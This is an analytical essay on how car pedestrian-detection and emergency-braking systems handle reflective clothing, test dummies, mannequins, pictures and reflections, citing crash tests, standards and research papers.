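Better measurements exist for ordinary clothes. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs from the 2023 model year for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US insurers fund. Each car approached a crosswalk at night at 40 km/h while an adult mannequin crossed from the near or far side. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Kidd and Spivey also varied the street lighting between 0, 10 and 20 lux. US highway officials recommend 20 lux for crosswalks.

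They ran every combination with low-beam headlights. They also tested the black outfit with high beams when there was no street lighting. That made 26 conditions per car, with up to three trials each.

| Vehicle | Trials | Trials with a collision | Average speed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | 98% |

These collision rates cover every outfit and level of lighting, so they don't measure the effect of reflective clothing. They also count a bump at 6 km/h the same as an impact at full speed. The speed reductions for each outfit are more informative:

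| Outfit (low beams) | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | None at 0 lux, some at 10 and 20 | 30%, 31% and 84% as lighting rose |
| White | Some at 10 and 20 lux | 34% on average |
| Reflective jacket | None | 53%, 58% and 62% as lighting rose |
| Reflective strips | None | None |

The CR-V didn't brake for black clothes on an unlit road either, so reflective material can't explain all its failures. With street lighting, it slowed for black clothes and for white clothes, but never for the reflective jacket or strips. On an unlit road, the CX-5 did better with the jacket than with black clothes, but it never slowed for the strips. Reflective clothing therefore helped or hurt this car's performance depending on where the reflective material was.

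Kidd and Spivey ran no statistical tests because they had only three cars, which performed very differently. But two of the cars didn't brake for the strips in any of the six combinations of lighting and crossing direction. The Forester, a car already on sale, stopped in time with all of these clothes, except in one trial with the strips at 10 lux.

### Why bright strips can hide a person

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so in headlights it looks bright to the driver and to a camera behind the windscreen. When someone wears strips of it on black clothes at night, a driver sees a few bright bars swinging together at the wrists, knees and ankles, and can recognise from their movement that someone is walking. Psychologists call this biological motion, and Kidd and Spivey placed the strips to produce it.

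A detector that looks for a complete body in each image can't use a rhythm that only appears across many images. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the strips as separate pieces instead of one human form, but they say the cause is unclear. Their explanation fits the strips better than the jacket, which covers the whole upper body. Perhaps the camera adjusted its exposure to the bright jacket, leaving the legs and head too dark to detect. Testing a mannequin covered completely in reflective material would help distinguish the two explanations, because its outline would be whole but very bright. If the CR-V braked for it, broken outlines would be the more likely cause.

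Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that didn't respond to the strips had radar. Reflective tape shouldn't hide a person from radar. Presumably the software would brake only after the camera confirmed that the object was a pedestrian.

Road workers wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent fabric, which might keep their outline whole. Kidd and Spivey left this question for later research. AAA, the American motorists' association, partly answered it in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). It tested four cars with a standard adult dummy, first in its usual clothes and then in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, of the highest visibility class for workwear. The dummy crossed an unlit road at walking pace in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h.

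| Car | Avoided dummy in usual clothes at night | Avoided dummy in high-visibility clothes at night |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Taken together, the cars avoided the dummy slightly more often in high-visibility clothes, in 13 runs out of 20 instead of 12. That average conceals the Accord, which gave no warning and didn't brake in any of the five runs. It had responded to the usual clothes in three runs, though too late to avoid contact in one. If clothing made no difference, the chance that all three responses would fall among the five runs with usual clothes is

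$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{10}{120} \approx 8\%$$

which is too high to rule out luck. The CR-V's similar failures make luck less likely, since both cars are Hondas.

By day, the Accord avoided the dummy in all ten runs, five in each outfit. The problem appeared only when headlights lit the clothing, which suggests that the reflected light was responsible. Software that had never learned to recognise workwear would not by itself explain the difference between day and night.

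AAA's drivers released the accelerator within half a second of a collision warning, so these results don't come from automatic braking alone. In daylight, with the dummy in its usual clothes, the Tesla warned the driver in all five runs but never applied its automatic brakes. Slowed by its electric motor, the car stopped 14 to 22 centimetres short of the dummy in three runs and hit it at about 26 km/h in the other two. AAA describes this slowing in its discussion as sufficient to avoid impact, but it was sufficient in only three of the five runs.

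### Dummies in approval and rating tests

The main standard for pedestrian dummies is ISO 19206-2, from 2018. *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method*, a study of tests for farm robots, describes a child dummy that the standard defines. The dummy represents a child of six or seven, and its clothing and visible skin must reflect 40% to 60% of near-infrared light at wavelengths of 850 to 910 nanometres, a range that includes the wavelengths of many lidars. The adult dummy in AAA's tests represents an average-sized man, 1.80 metres tall, and has moving limbs.

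*Field Calibration of the Optical Properties of Pedestrian Targets* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard also limits the change in the clothing's reflectance with viewing angle to 20%. A reflective vest sends far more light back in one direction than in others, so a dummy wearing one would probably break this limit. The standard makes tests repeatable partly by excluding the kind of clothing that the Hondas failed to respond to.

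Several official schemes test cars with dummies like these. In the European Union and other places that apply UN vehicle rules, an authority approves each type of car before sale. UN Regulation 152 sets the test for automatic emergency braking in cars and light vans, and requires the pedestrian target to follow ISO 19206-2. Every new car sold in the EU since July 2026 has needed automatic braking for pedestrians. Euro NCAP, which gives cars star ratings, also uses the child dummy, and crash avoidance is one of the four parts of the rating under its 2026 protocols.

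In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) requires new light vehicles to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and to brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The standard's tests use adult and child mannequins. NHTSA (2024), the federal regulator, gave manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply, with an extra year for small manufacturers.

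On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to 1 September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 cars performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The change is still a proposal, so the 2029 deadline stands for now, although some accounts treat the change as final, including Land Line's *NHTSA* and the title of the agency's own press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Carmakers have challenged the rule in court, but the court put the case on hold in February 2025.

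AAA's results make the agency's concern plausible. Only the Camry avoided the dummy in every night run, and those runs were at 25 mph. A car needs more than three times as much distance to stop from 45 mph as from 25 mph.

A detector that rejected every mannequin would fail all these tests if braking depended on it, so manufacturers have good reason to make sure their software recognises the standard dummy, and perhaps to train it on images of the dummy. Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed specifications may encourage narrow designs that work less well on real roads. Carrier Management reports that the standard dummy in IIHS tests wears a black shirt and blue trousers, and that the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's night test. That rating was evidently a poor guide to how the car would respond to other clothes, though this doesn't prove that Honda designed its system around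 the dummy. Kidd and Spivey recommend varying the clothes between tests, which would make it harder for a system to pass by recognising one familiar outfit.

A dummy's appearance can also change through use. Wang and colleagues compared a new dummy with one that test teams had repeatedly hit and reassembled for more than six months. On the side facing the car, the worn dummy's surface had become smoother and reflected about 25% more light. The worn dummy was easier to detect, so a car could score better because the test team used an old one. The study examined only one dummy of each kind, which is enough to justify checking dummies regularly but not to estimate how many past results are wrong.

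According to *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method*, the manufacturer says that the child dummy doesn't represent the worst case for any sensor, because it only has to test driver-assistance systems. The researchers changed some of the dummy's properties for their own tests, since their farm robots would have no human on board to correct a mistake. A robotaxi without a driver needs a harder test for the same reason.

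### Road users without a standard dummy

Wang and colleagues list the ISO standards for test targets published between 2018 and 2021. The list includes standards for vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist targets, but none for wheelchair users or e-scooter riders. Later standards or private manufacturers may have filled these gaps.

The pedestrian dummies also don't represent many people on foot. The child dummy is modeled on someone much bigger than the two-year-old who fell in front of a Waymo car in San Francisco. A test team could lay an adult dummy on the ground to check for the kind of fault that Zoox found, but a dummy with realistic radar and infrared properties when upright may not have them when lying down. The standard adult size also varies by country, and Hunan University has set different dimensions for adult dummies based on average Chinese bodies.

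Leaving a type of road user out of a rating test affects which problems manufacturers solve first. If the test doesn't include a wheelchair user, getting better at detecting wheelchair users can't raise a car's rating, while an improvement that costs the same and helps the car detect the standard dummy can.

### From dummies to people

Researchers cannot safely drive cars at volunteers at 40 km/h to check whether success with dummies carries over to people, but crash records offer indirect evidence. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022), which Kidd and Spivey cite, found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27%. It found no evidence of a benefit in the dark without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning.

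Dummy tests show the same weakness in the dark, so they seem to reveal at least one real problem. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (2024), by Kidd and three colleagues, analysed 5,894 trials with 212 vehicles. On average, cars braked later and slowed less at night with low beams than by day or with high beams.

The size of the benefit is harder to compare between tests and real crashes. In AAA's daytime tests, the cars avoided the dummy in its usual clothes in 18 of 20 runs (90%), compared with a 27% reduction in real crashes. But those crashes involved older systems, higher speeds, turns and darkness, so the gap doesn't show that dummies are easier to detect than people.

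Researchers could compare people and dummies more directly, without any car having to brake, by recording both from a parked car as they cross the same stretch of closed road in the same clothes and light. They could then run one detector on both sets of recordings and compare the distances at which it first detected each. The recordings should include people who limp, run or stop halfway, because a dummy on a platform moves more evenly than most pedestrians. If the detector found dummies at 60 metres but people only at 45, a passing result in an official test would overstate the car's safety.

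### The Dawn Project and Tesla

In 2022, the Dawn Project, a safety advocacy group founded by Dan O'Dowd, ran a television campaign against Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires human supervision. One of its videos shows a Tesla running over child-sized mannequins while, according to the group, the system was on. In a letter dated 11 August, Tesla demanded that the group take the videos down and called them "defamatory" and "misleading" (Reuters, *Tesla wants videos of its cars running over child dummies taken down*, 2022). Fortune (2022) put the number of views at a million. O'Dowd called the letter mostly marketing propaganda and repeated his claim that the cars could run over a child in a safety vest (Newshub, 2022).

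Tesla and the Dawn Project disagreed about whether Full Self-Driving was on during the test. The South African news site IOL reports that Tesla's letter relied on an investigation by the website Electrek, which alleged that the system "never engaged". *Tesla demands removal of video of cars hitting child-size mannequins*, apparently a copy of the same article posted on a Tesla owners' forum, adds that the Dawn Project responded with raw data and other information indicating that the system was on. An independent examination of the car's log would be the best way to settle this.

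According to the forum copy, Tesla also complained that the Dawn Project had misrepresented the company's technology and disregarded tests by independent agencies. Such agencies also use dummies to test pedestrian braking, so Tesla was objecting to how the Dawn Project ran its test, and hardly to the use of a mannequin.

A car should brake for any solid, child-sized object in its path, so hitting a mannequin would be hard to defend even if the software had correctly recognised that it wasn't a child. A video that a Tesla supporter made in reply also casts doubt on the idea that such recognition explains the collision. According to IOL, the car in the video slowly approached a child-sized mannequin and then a real child, and stopped for each. Newshub reports that a couple volunteered their child for the demonstration. YouTube removed the video, and regulators and police have urged people not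 to use children in such tests.

A single slow demonstration can't show how the car would behave at 40 km/h. In later tests by AAA, a 2025 Model 3 usually braked for an adult dummy at night. But AAA was testing the car's automatic emergency braking three years after the dispute, so its results don't show what happened in the Dawn Project's video. A convincing repeat would use a standard child dummy and several runs at stated speeds, with an independent record of whether the system was on and whether the driver was pressing the accelerator.

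### How to label a mannequin

Salay and Czarnecki do not count a realistic mannequin as a pedestrian. Klugmann, Penquitt and their colleagues implied the same answer in their labelling experiments by asking annotators whether the object was human. That label is right for someone studying how people use a street, but it creates a conflict for a developer who also has to pass FMVSS 127, because a detector that learned the rule perfectly would ignore the dummy on the test track.

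Annotators could label mannequins as pedestrians, which suits the braking tests but trains the car to slow down for displays outside clothes shops. If they left mannequins unlabelled, training would usually treat them as background, so the detector would learn that a still, upright human shape can be background. This is more dangerous, because many people waiting at the kerb look much the same. Marking mannequins as regions to ignore, as Zhang and colleagues did with doubtful people, avoids teaching the detector this but doesn't train it to tell mannequins from people.

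A separate class for mannequins and statues would provide that practice. But when a figure is almost as likely to be a person as a mannequin, later steps may receive only the label "mannequin", and the car may not prepare to brake for it.

It seems better to record both whether a figure has a human shape and whether it is a real person. A car could brake for anything human-shaped in its path, and consider whether the figure is a real person only when deciding how much room to give it beside the road. The car would then brake for the standard dummy in an approval test without anyone having to label the dummy a person. The label could also record annotators' doubt. If 3 out of 11 annotators think a figure in a shop doorway is real, the label would be "human shape, 27% likely to be a person", and the car would still leave it some room.

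Statues are usually easier to identify than shop mannequins because they stay in one place for years and often stand on a plinth. But a street performer painted silver and standing still on a box looks like a statue in any single photograph. An annotator with a longer video might see the performer bow after receiving a coin, but a passing car's sensors would probably record only a few seconds in which the performer stays still.

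## Pictures and reflections of people

A detector learns to recognise people from features such as faces, clothes and outlines, and a camera image of a photograph or reflection can contain the same features as an image of the person. The detector can therefore report a person where there is none. A photograph of a woman on the side of a bus can be detected when she is not there, and her reflection in a shop window appears some metres from where she is standing. A statue, by contrast, is a physical object at the place where the detector reports it.

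Detectors also make this error without an attacker. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, examined the mistakes of their best detector on ordinary street images from 31 European cities. Clothes, pictures of people and reflections were among the main things it mistook for pedestrians. When they raised the confidence threshold to reduce false detections, pictures and reflections made up a growing share of those that remained. This makes sense, because a high threshold first removes doubtful detections, such as a bush with a vaguely human outline, while an advertisement shows a well-lit person in full detail. Raising the threshold until it excluded posters would probably exclude many real people first.

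Owen and Chang (2019), in *Detecting Reflections by Combining Semantic and Instance Segmentation*, attribute the mistaking of reflections for people to a loss of context. Many detectors first propose a region and then classify it, and by the second step they have lost much of the information about the surroundings. Owen and Chang combined such a detector with a network that labels every pixel by what it belongs to. If the detector finds a person where the other network finds only the front of a building, the person may be a reflection. This method doesn't require anyone to label the windows.

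### What gives a picture away

Size is one clue. A single camera can't measure distance directly, but on a flat road software can estimate it from the point where a figure's feet seem to touch the ground. Suppose that the camera is at height $h_c$ and that a printed figure of height $H$ has its feet at height $b$ above the road. Software that assumes the feet are on the road will estimate the figure's height as

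$$\hat{H} = \frac{h_c}{h_c - b}\,H$$

With the camera at 1.5 metres, software that assumes people's feet touch the road will calculate that a life-size 1.75-metre woman printed on a bus with her feet a metre above the road is 5.25 metres tall and three times as far away as the bus. It can safely reject that result. For a bus-stop poster of the same woman with her feet only 20 centimetres up, the calculated height is 2.02 metres, which is tall but possible. A real woman of the same height on a 15-centimetre kerb gives 1.94 metres. The check can therefore reject high or oversized pictures, but not life-size ones near the ground. It is also less reliable on hills.

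Depth is a better clue at close range. Laser returns from a poster lie on one flat surface, while those from a person are nearer than those from the background. Movement also helps, because a woman printed on a bus moves only with the bus and never swings her legs. A woman on a video screen can swing her legs, but she can't walk past the edge of the screen.

A car can also compare data from its sensors. If the camera shows a person standing in the lane but the lidar detects only flat road there, the figure is probably a picture or a projection. This evidence is weaker at a distance, because a real person far away may return very few laser pulses.

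Most of these clues fail for reflections. A flat window forms an image of a woman as far behind the glass as she is in front of it. The image is the right size for its apparent distance, has depth, and moves as she walks. Its position inside a building and the real woman nearby, moving in step with it, reveal that it is a reflection. On a wet road, the reflection appears upside down below her feet. If the detector stretches her bounding box downwards to include it, software that estimates distance from the bottom of the box will place her too close to the car.

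### False objects in lidar

Lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, assuming the pulse travelled in a straight line. If a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits a woman and comes back the same way, the lidar places her behind the mirror, at a distance equal to the length of the path from the lidar to the mirror to her. The camera records her image in the same place. Both sensors then detect a person where there is none, so a rule that accepts any object detected by both will accept the reflection as a real person.

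Glass complicates lidar readings more than a mirror does because it reflects part of each pulse and lets the rest through. One pulse aimed at a shop window can return from the pane, from a chair inside and, by reflection, from someone on the pavement. In *Ghost-FWL*, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) call the false points created by reflections "ghosts". They say that newer lidars are more prone to them, because a sensor sensitive enough to detect more distant objects also picks up weak, indirect returns.

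Commercial lidars usually output only processed points. Ikeda and colleagues used the sensor's raw signal, which records the strength of the returning light over time. The signal has up to 700 steps of about a nanosecond, each equivalent to about 15 centimetres of range, so it reaches about 105 metres. The team recorded 10 places with a lot of glass, four of them indoors, and labelled the peaks in 24,412 frames as object, glass, ghost or noise. They trained a network on these labels to find the ghosts, and removing them cut ghost-induced false detections by a factor of up to 50.

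That is a large improvement, though a car would need a lidar that makes the raw signal available. The labels are also less reliable for moving people. The team first mapped each place, then labelled a peak as an object if it lay close to something on the map, and as a ghost if it came through or off glass and matched nothing on the map. Someone who walked in after the mapping also matches nothing, so labelling that person correctly depends on the experts who checked the results.

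*MirrorGuard* (2026) tested how the error affects braking in a simulation with Autoware's driving software. A mirror reflected the car's own image back to its lidar. In every run with the mirror, the car stopped and a following vehicle rear-ended it. Neither happened in the runs without the mirror.

In one arrangement, the software first labelled the false object a car. As the real car drew closer, less of the reflection was visible, the score for "car" fell, and the tracker deleted the object. False returns kept arriving, and the software started a new track that it displayed as a pedestrian. Nobody was at that spot, and the laser returns came from the car itself.

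The filter proposed in *MirrorGuard* removed over 98% of the false returns in these runs, and the following vehicle no longer hit the car. The braking results still need confirmation on a test track. Ikeda and colleagues warn that simulated reflections are physically inaccurate, and they say CARLA, the simulator used here, doesn't support multiple bounces by itself.

### Three ways to label a picture

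EuroCity Persons puts pictures and reflections of people in a separate object class. The dataset also has tags for real people who are "behind glass" or "sitting-lying", and its benchmark ignores anyone with either tag. Ignoring people behind glass makes sense when they are customers inside a shop, but a woman on the far side of a parked car may be visible only through its windows. If annotators apply the tag literally, the benchmark ignores her too, although she could be about to step into the road.

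For CityPersons, Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to mark posters, statues, mannequins and reflections as regions to ignore. The annotators may well have missed some of these, because they had to search whole images for them, whereas a tool used existing outlines to show them the real people one at a time. Annotators for *WiderPerson* (2019), a dataset of crowded scenes, also marked regions with "fake" humans. The dataset contains 13,433 ignored regions in 13,382 images, about one per image, though some of these regions may contain other things.

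| Label for a poster figure | What training usually teaches | If the detector reports a person there |
|---|---|---|
| None | This human shape is background | False detection |
| Separate class or attribute | How pictures differ from people, if training uses the label | False detection or ignored, as the scorer chooses |
| Ignored region | Nothing | Ignored |

Braun and colleagues chose strict scoring, which counts detecting a person on a poster as a false detection because it would be one in a car. They point out that anybody can easily change this. If a detector makes 100 false detections in 1,000 images, 30 of them on pictures and reflections, its rate is 0.10 per image under strict scoring and 0.07 if the benchmark ignores those 30.

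The choice also affects the miss rate, because benchmarks compare detectors at fixed rates of false detections. If detections of pictures don't count as false, a developer can lower the confidence threshold until the false detection rate is back at 0.10, and the detector will find more real people. Its published miss rate improves, although the detector itself hasn't changed and would still report posters as people.

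Annotators can also label a convincing picture as a pedestrian by mistake. Braun and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by adding a half-trained detector's 11,000 most confident false detections to the training data as pedestrians. That made one false pedestrian for every ten real ones, and the average miss rate rose from 9.4% to 12.7%. Adding twice as many boxes at random places made no difference. This suggests that labels on things that look human do much more harm than random mistakes, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pictures and reflections, because the 11,000 can't all have been those.

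An annotation guide can prevent some of this through its wording. Schwirten and colleagues based their ambiguity scores on the question of whether something is a human being, and an annotator could reasonably say that a photographed woman is one. The later KITTI relabelling uses the clearer term "real human".

A separate label seems the best of the three options because a developer can convert it into either of the others. As with mannequins, the label works better as an attribute than as a class.

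### Projected people in 2020

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed that driver-assistance systems then on sale reacted to images of things that weren't there. They tested a Tesla Model X with two generations of hardware and the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but does not control the car.

| System | Image | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model X | Pedestrian projected on the road | Braked |
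| Tesla Model X | Road sign within an advertisement on a screen | Stopped in the road |
| Mobileye 630 | Road sign, projected or on a screen | Gave a false notification |

In the pedestrian test, on a closed road, the Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 mph. In traffic, this mild slowing would be less dangerous than the stop for the road sign. The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a solid object where the projected pedestrian appeared. Nassi and colleagues think that the software probably followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and relied on the camera alone. There is a good reason for this policy, because a car that brakes only when a second sensor confirms the person won't brake for real people whom that sensor misses, even though it will avoid braking for projections.

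The team proposed a filter that uses only the camera. Four small networks assess an object's light, surroundings, surface and depth, and a fifth combines their results. The filter identified 99.4% of the false objects without rejecting a real one, but the team had set its threshold so that it would reject no real object in the test. The lack of wrongly rejected objects is therefore not an independent finding.

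They also trained and tested the filter on road signs, which are easier to check than people. A sign belongs on a post or a gantry, so one in the middle of the road is suspicious, but people turn up almost anywhere. Unusual brightness helps expose a projected sign at night, but a real road worker in a reflective jacket can be the brightest thing in the image. Wrongly rejecting a person is also more dangerous than wrongly rejecting a sign, because the car may fail to brake rather than miss a speed limit. The 99.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the filter would handle pedestrians.

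### Newer detectors and flat images

Camera-only systems have since begun to place objects directly in three dimensions, which might be expected to expose a flat picture. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) suggests otherwise. Its main subject is images designed to fool detectors, but for comparison it also used ordinary photographs of vehicles as posters. With a tolerance of 2 metres on position, the photographs caused false detections in these shares of cases:

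| Detector | No poster | Random pattern | Photograph of a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet-R50 | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% |
| BEVDet-SwinT | 1.2% | 1.7% | 25.7% |
| BEVDet4D-R50 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% |
| BEVDet4D-SwinT | 1.2% | 1.4% | 23.4% |

The two BEVDet4D versions combine successive images, so they could in principle use movement to recognise a flat surface. One had the highest rate in the table and the other the lowest, so combining images evidently doesn't ensure that a network uses them this way. The photographs showed vehicles, and the rates for pictures of people could be higher or lower.

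*PHANTOM* (2025) tested images that look right only from the approaching car's position. In simulation, the images fooled several detectors in different weather and light, mostly when the car was within 9 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.65 seconds, which leaves little time to compare successive camera frames before deciding whether to brake.

These experiments used simulations, recorded images or closed roads, so they don't show how often cars on public streets brake for advertisements and reflections. Such braking poses a real risk to following traffic, but the size of that risk is unknown. The errors in EuroCity Persons are the closest thing to evidence from everyday traffic, and they come from a detector that processed single images and didn't control a car.

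### A real person in front of a poster

If false people cause needless braking, it is tempting to add a rule that the car should ignore flat people. The rule works for the woman on the bus, but not for every real person near a flat surface:

| Scene | What "ignore flat people" does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Woman printed on a bus | Ignores her | Correct |
| Man walking a metre in front of a poster | Keeps him, if the sensors separate him from it | Usually correct |
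| Man leaning on a poster, far away | May treat him as part of it | Missed detection |
| Woman behind a glass door, with laser returns only from the pane | May ignore her | Missed detection |
| Reflection of a person in a window | Keeps it, because it has depth | False detection |

The farther the man stands from the poster, the more easily a camera can separate the two. The camera in the example with children shows an adult 50 pixels tall at 70 metres. Suppose a man stands 20 metres ahead of it and 4 metres to the side of the car's path, one metre in front of a poster. After the car has driven 5 metres, he has shifted by about 8 pixels against the poster, which software can measure. If he is only 10 centimetres in front of it, the shift is less than one pixel. Lidar does better here because his chest is nearer than the poster even when his back touches it, but only if enough pulses hit him.

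He can also disappear before anything checks whether he is flat. Detectors often report the same person several times, so they keep the most confident box and delete others that overlap it too much. Braun and colleagues used an overlap limit of 0.5 and found that this step deleted real people in crowds. Suppose that the man and a printed figure behind him look the same size, and that each has a box 0.6 metres wide. If their centres are a distance $d$ apart sideways, the overlap is

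$$\frac{0.6 - d}{0.6 + d}$$

which is above 0.5 whenever $d$ is less than 20 centimetres. If the printed figure is better lit, its box may have the higher score, and the detector deletes the man's. The rule about flat people then removes the printed figure, and the car is left with nobody at all.

Checking for flatness before deleting overlapping boxes would avoid this failure. It is safer still to keep the figure on the list, marked as probably a picture. The car has to avoid the bus anyway, so a person printed on it rarely requires extra braking. The estimate should instead change the figure's predicted path, since a printed figure moves only with the bus. If the man in front of the poster moves, the car still has him on its list.

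### Someone seen first in a window

A reflection may be false about where a person is and still be good evidence that the person exists. Imagine a street with a van parked at the kerb and a shop window on the far side of the pavement. A woman behind the van is out of the car's direct view, but the car can see her in the window. Measured sideways from the car's path, let $w$ be the distance to the glass, which runs parallel to the road, and $x'$ the distance to her image. Her real distance is

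$$x = 2w - x'$$

If the glass is 7 metres to the side and her reflection appears at 9.5 metres, she is at 4.5 metres, just behind the van. She might walk 4 metres round the back of the van before she comes into direct view, which takes about 3 seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels 25 metres in that time, enough to slow down comfortably. The car loses this warning if its software deletes her reflection as a false object or classifies it as a customer inside the shop.

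The difficulty is that a customer standing 2.5 metres inside the shop would appear in the same place. Driving on doesn't settle it, because the image in a flat window stays put like a real object. The car can instead check the spot in front of the glass where a reflected person would have to be:

- If it can see a person there, moving in step with the image, the image is a reflection and the car needs to track only the person.
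- If it can see the spot and nobody is there, the figure is probably behind the glass.
- If something hides the spot, the car should allow for a person there.

Working out a reflected person's real position is simple geometry if the location of the glass is known. Ikeda and colleagues' labels could help because they distinguish glass from ghosts, but their method deletes the ghosts, including those of real people. For driving, it would be better to move a person-shaped ghost to its mirrored position and keep it as a possible person when that position is out of view.

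The formula does not work for the curved mirrors that road authorities put up at blind corners, which make everything look smaller and further away. Drivers use these mirrors to see whether someone is coming, though they can't judge the distance well. An automated car could use them in the same limited way, approaching the corner slowly when it detects a moving figure in the mirror.

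## How published requirements have described the class

SMIRK is an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. Swedish researchers and engineers built it in order to publish a complete safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) includes the system's safety requirements, so anyone can check how the wording treats a wheelchair user or a mannequin.

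SMIRK is meant to help a human driver on a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Radar tracks objects ahead. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training images, and a few programmed rules exclude impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

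### Irrespective of pose, size and appearance

The top requirement is that SMIRK shall brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". Under the numerical targets that follow from it, the software must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%, miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres, and place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. Under three more requirements, it must identify pedestrians within 50 metres "irrespective of" their upright pose, size and appearance.

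None of these requirements defines a pedestrian. The three about variety are examples of what Salay and Czarnecki call invariants, which are changes to an image that must not change the answer. If $F(I)$ is the yes-or-no answer for image $I$ and $g$ is a change such as a different coat, the requirement is

$$F(g(I)) = F(I)$$

The formula requires a detector to give the same answer for a woman in a red coat as in a blue one, but it doesn't specify what that answer should be. A detector that ignored wheelchair users whatever they wore would satisfy it, so somebody has to decide first that a wheelchair user is a pedestrian.

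Borg and colleagues chose the word "upright" deliberately, explaining that SMIRK is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road. The range of "appearance" is also limited, though less obviously, because the team treated the simulator's catalogue of human figures as the full range of people SMIRK would encounter. The catalogue contains three women and three men in casual or office clothes, a boy, and a male construction worker.

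The training images showed three of the adults, and the final verification used the boy, the construction worker and one of the women. The detector missed only 210 of about 152,000 images of these new figures within 80 metres. This is good evidence that it could generalise from three figures to three others in a simulator, where everything is scripted, but weak evidence that it would detect pedestrians "irrespective of appearance" on a real road.

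### When the unfamiliar object is a person

To prevent needless braking, another requirement says that the software shall reject false positive input "that does not resemble the training data". The second network does this job. It is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Because it has practised only on the training images, it should rebuild familiar things well and strange things badly. The software compares each pixel value $x_i$ with its rebuilt value $x_i'$ and computes the average squared error over all $n$ values:

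$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x_i')^2$$

If $e$ is above 0.004, the software rejects the object as an anomaly. In tests with simple solids, such as cubes and pyramids, that crossed the road, it rejected all of them, and the number of images with false detections within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23.

It also rejected people. The published results include separate figures for men, women and children, and in the verification data each of these groups consists of a single figure, with about 67,500 images of each:

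| Figure | Images missed by the detector alone | Images missed with the familiarity check |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Nearly all of SMIRK's failures to detect the boy were at more than 80 metres, outside its domain. Its failures to detect the worker are more worrying, because all those added by the check were at less than 50 metres. The detector recognised him almost every time, but the check then discarded him in 2,546 images, presumably because nobody in the training images was dressed for roadworks. SMIRK still met its target, missing 3.2% of all pedestrians within 50 metres against a limit of 7%.

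A single rejection can matter a good deal because SMIRK never re-evaluates an object it has rejected. In simulation, the car braked for the worker in all four scripted scenarios that included him, but four are too few to rule out an occasional rejection. The car also braked in the other 21 scenarios with pedestrians. It hit the pedestrian in only two of the 25, and in both the pedestrian started 20 metres away or less.

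The team accepted this risk because of its hazard analysis. Missing a pedestrian could easily be fatal, but the driver could still brake. Needless braking could also be fatal, and the driver would have no chance to counteract it. This reasoning depends on an attentive driver, which Uber's test car in Tempe did not have, and a driverless car has no driver.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest nearly the opposite treatment of doubt. When a pedestrian detector reports somebody with low confidence, their fallback rule treats any object below their 8-foot height limit as a pedestrian, and the car plans more cautiously around it. The rule would give extra room to a worker in strange clothes, and occasionally to a dustbin. SMIRK has a stronger reason to avoid false alarms, because giving a dustbin extra room is much less serious than emergency braking for one. But a requirement to reject unfamiliar objects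 makes a system more likely to miss people unlike those in its training data.

### Three road users and one text

The requirements don't clearly settle whether SMIRK should brake for a wheelchair user. She is sitting, but not on the road, and engineers could disagree about whether her pose counts as upright. In practice, the team neither trained nor tested the detector on wheelchair users, because the data requirements call for pedestrians "of a type that may appear in the ODD", the operational design domain, and the team derived those types from a catalogue without wheelchairs. The familiarity check might make things worse. Before the check, the software stretches the contents of each box to the average proportions of the pedestrians in the development data. A person in a wheelchair seen from the side would come out unnaturally narrow, and so less familiar.

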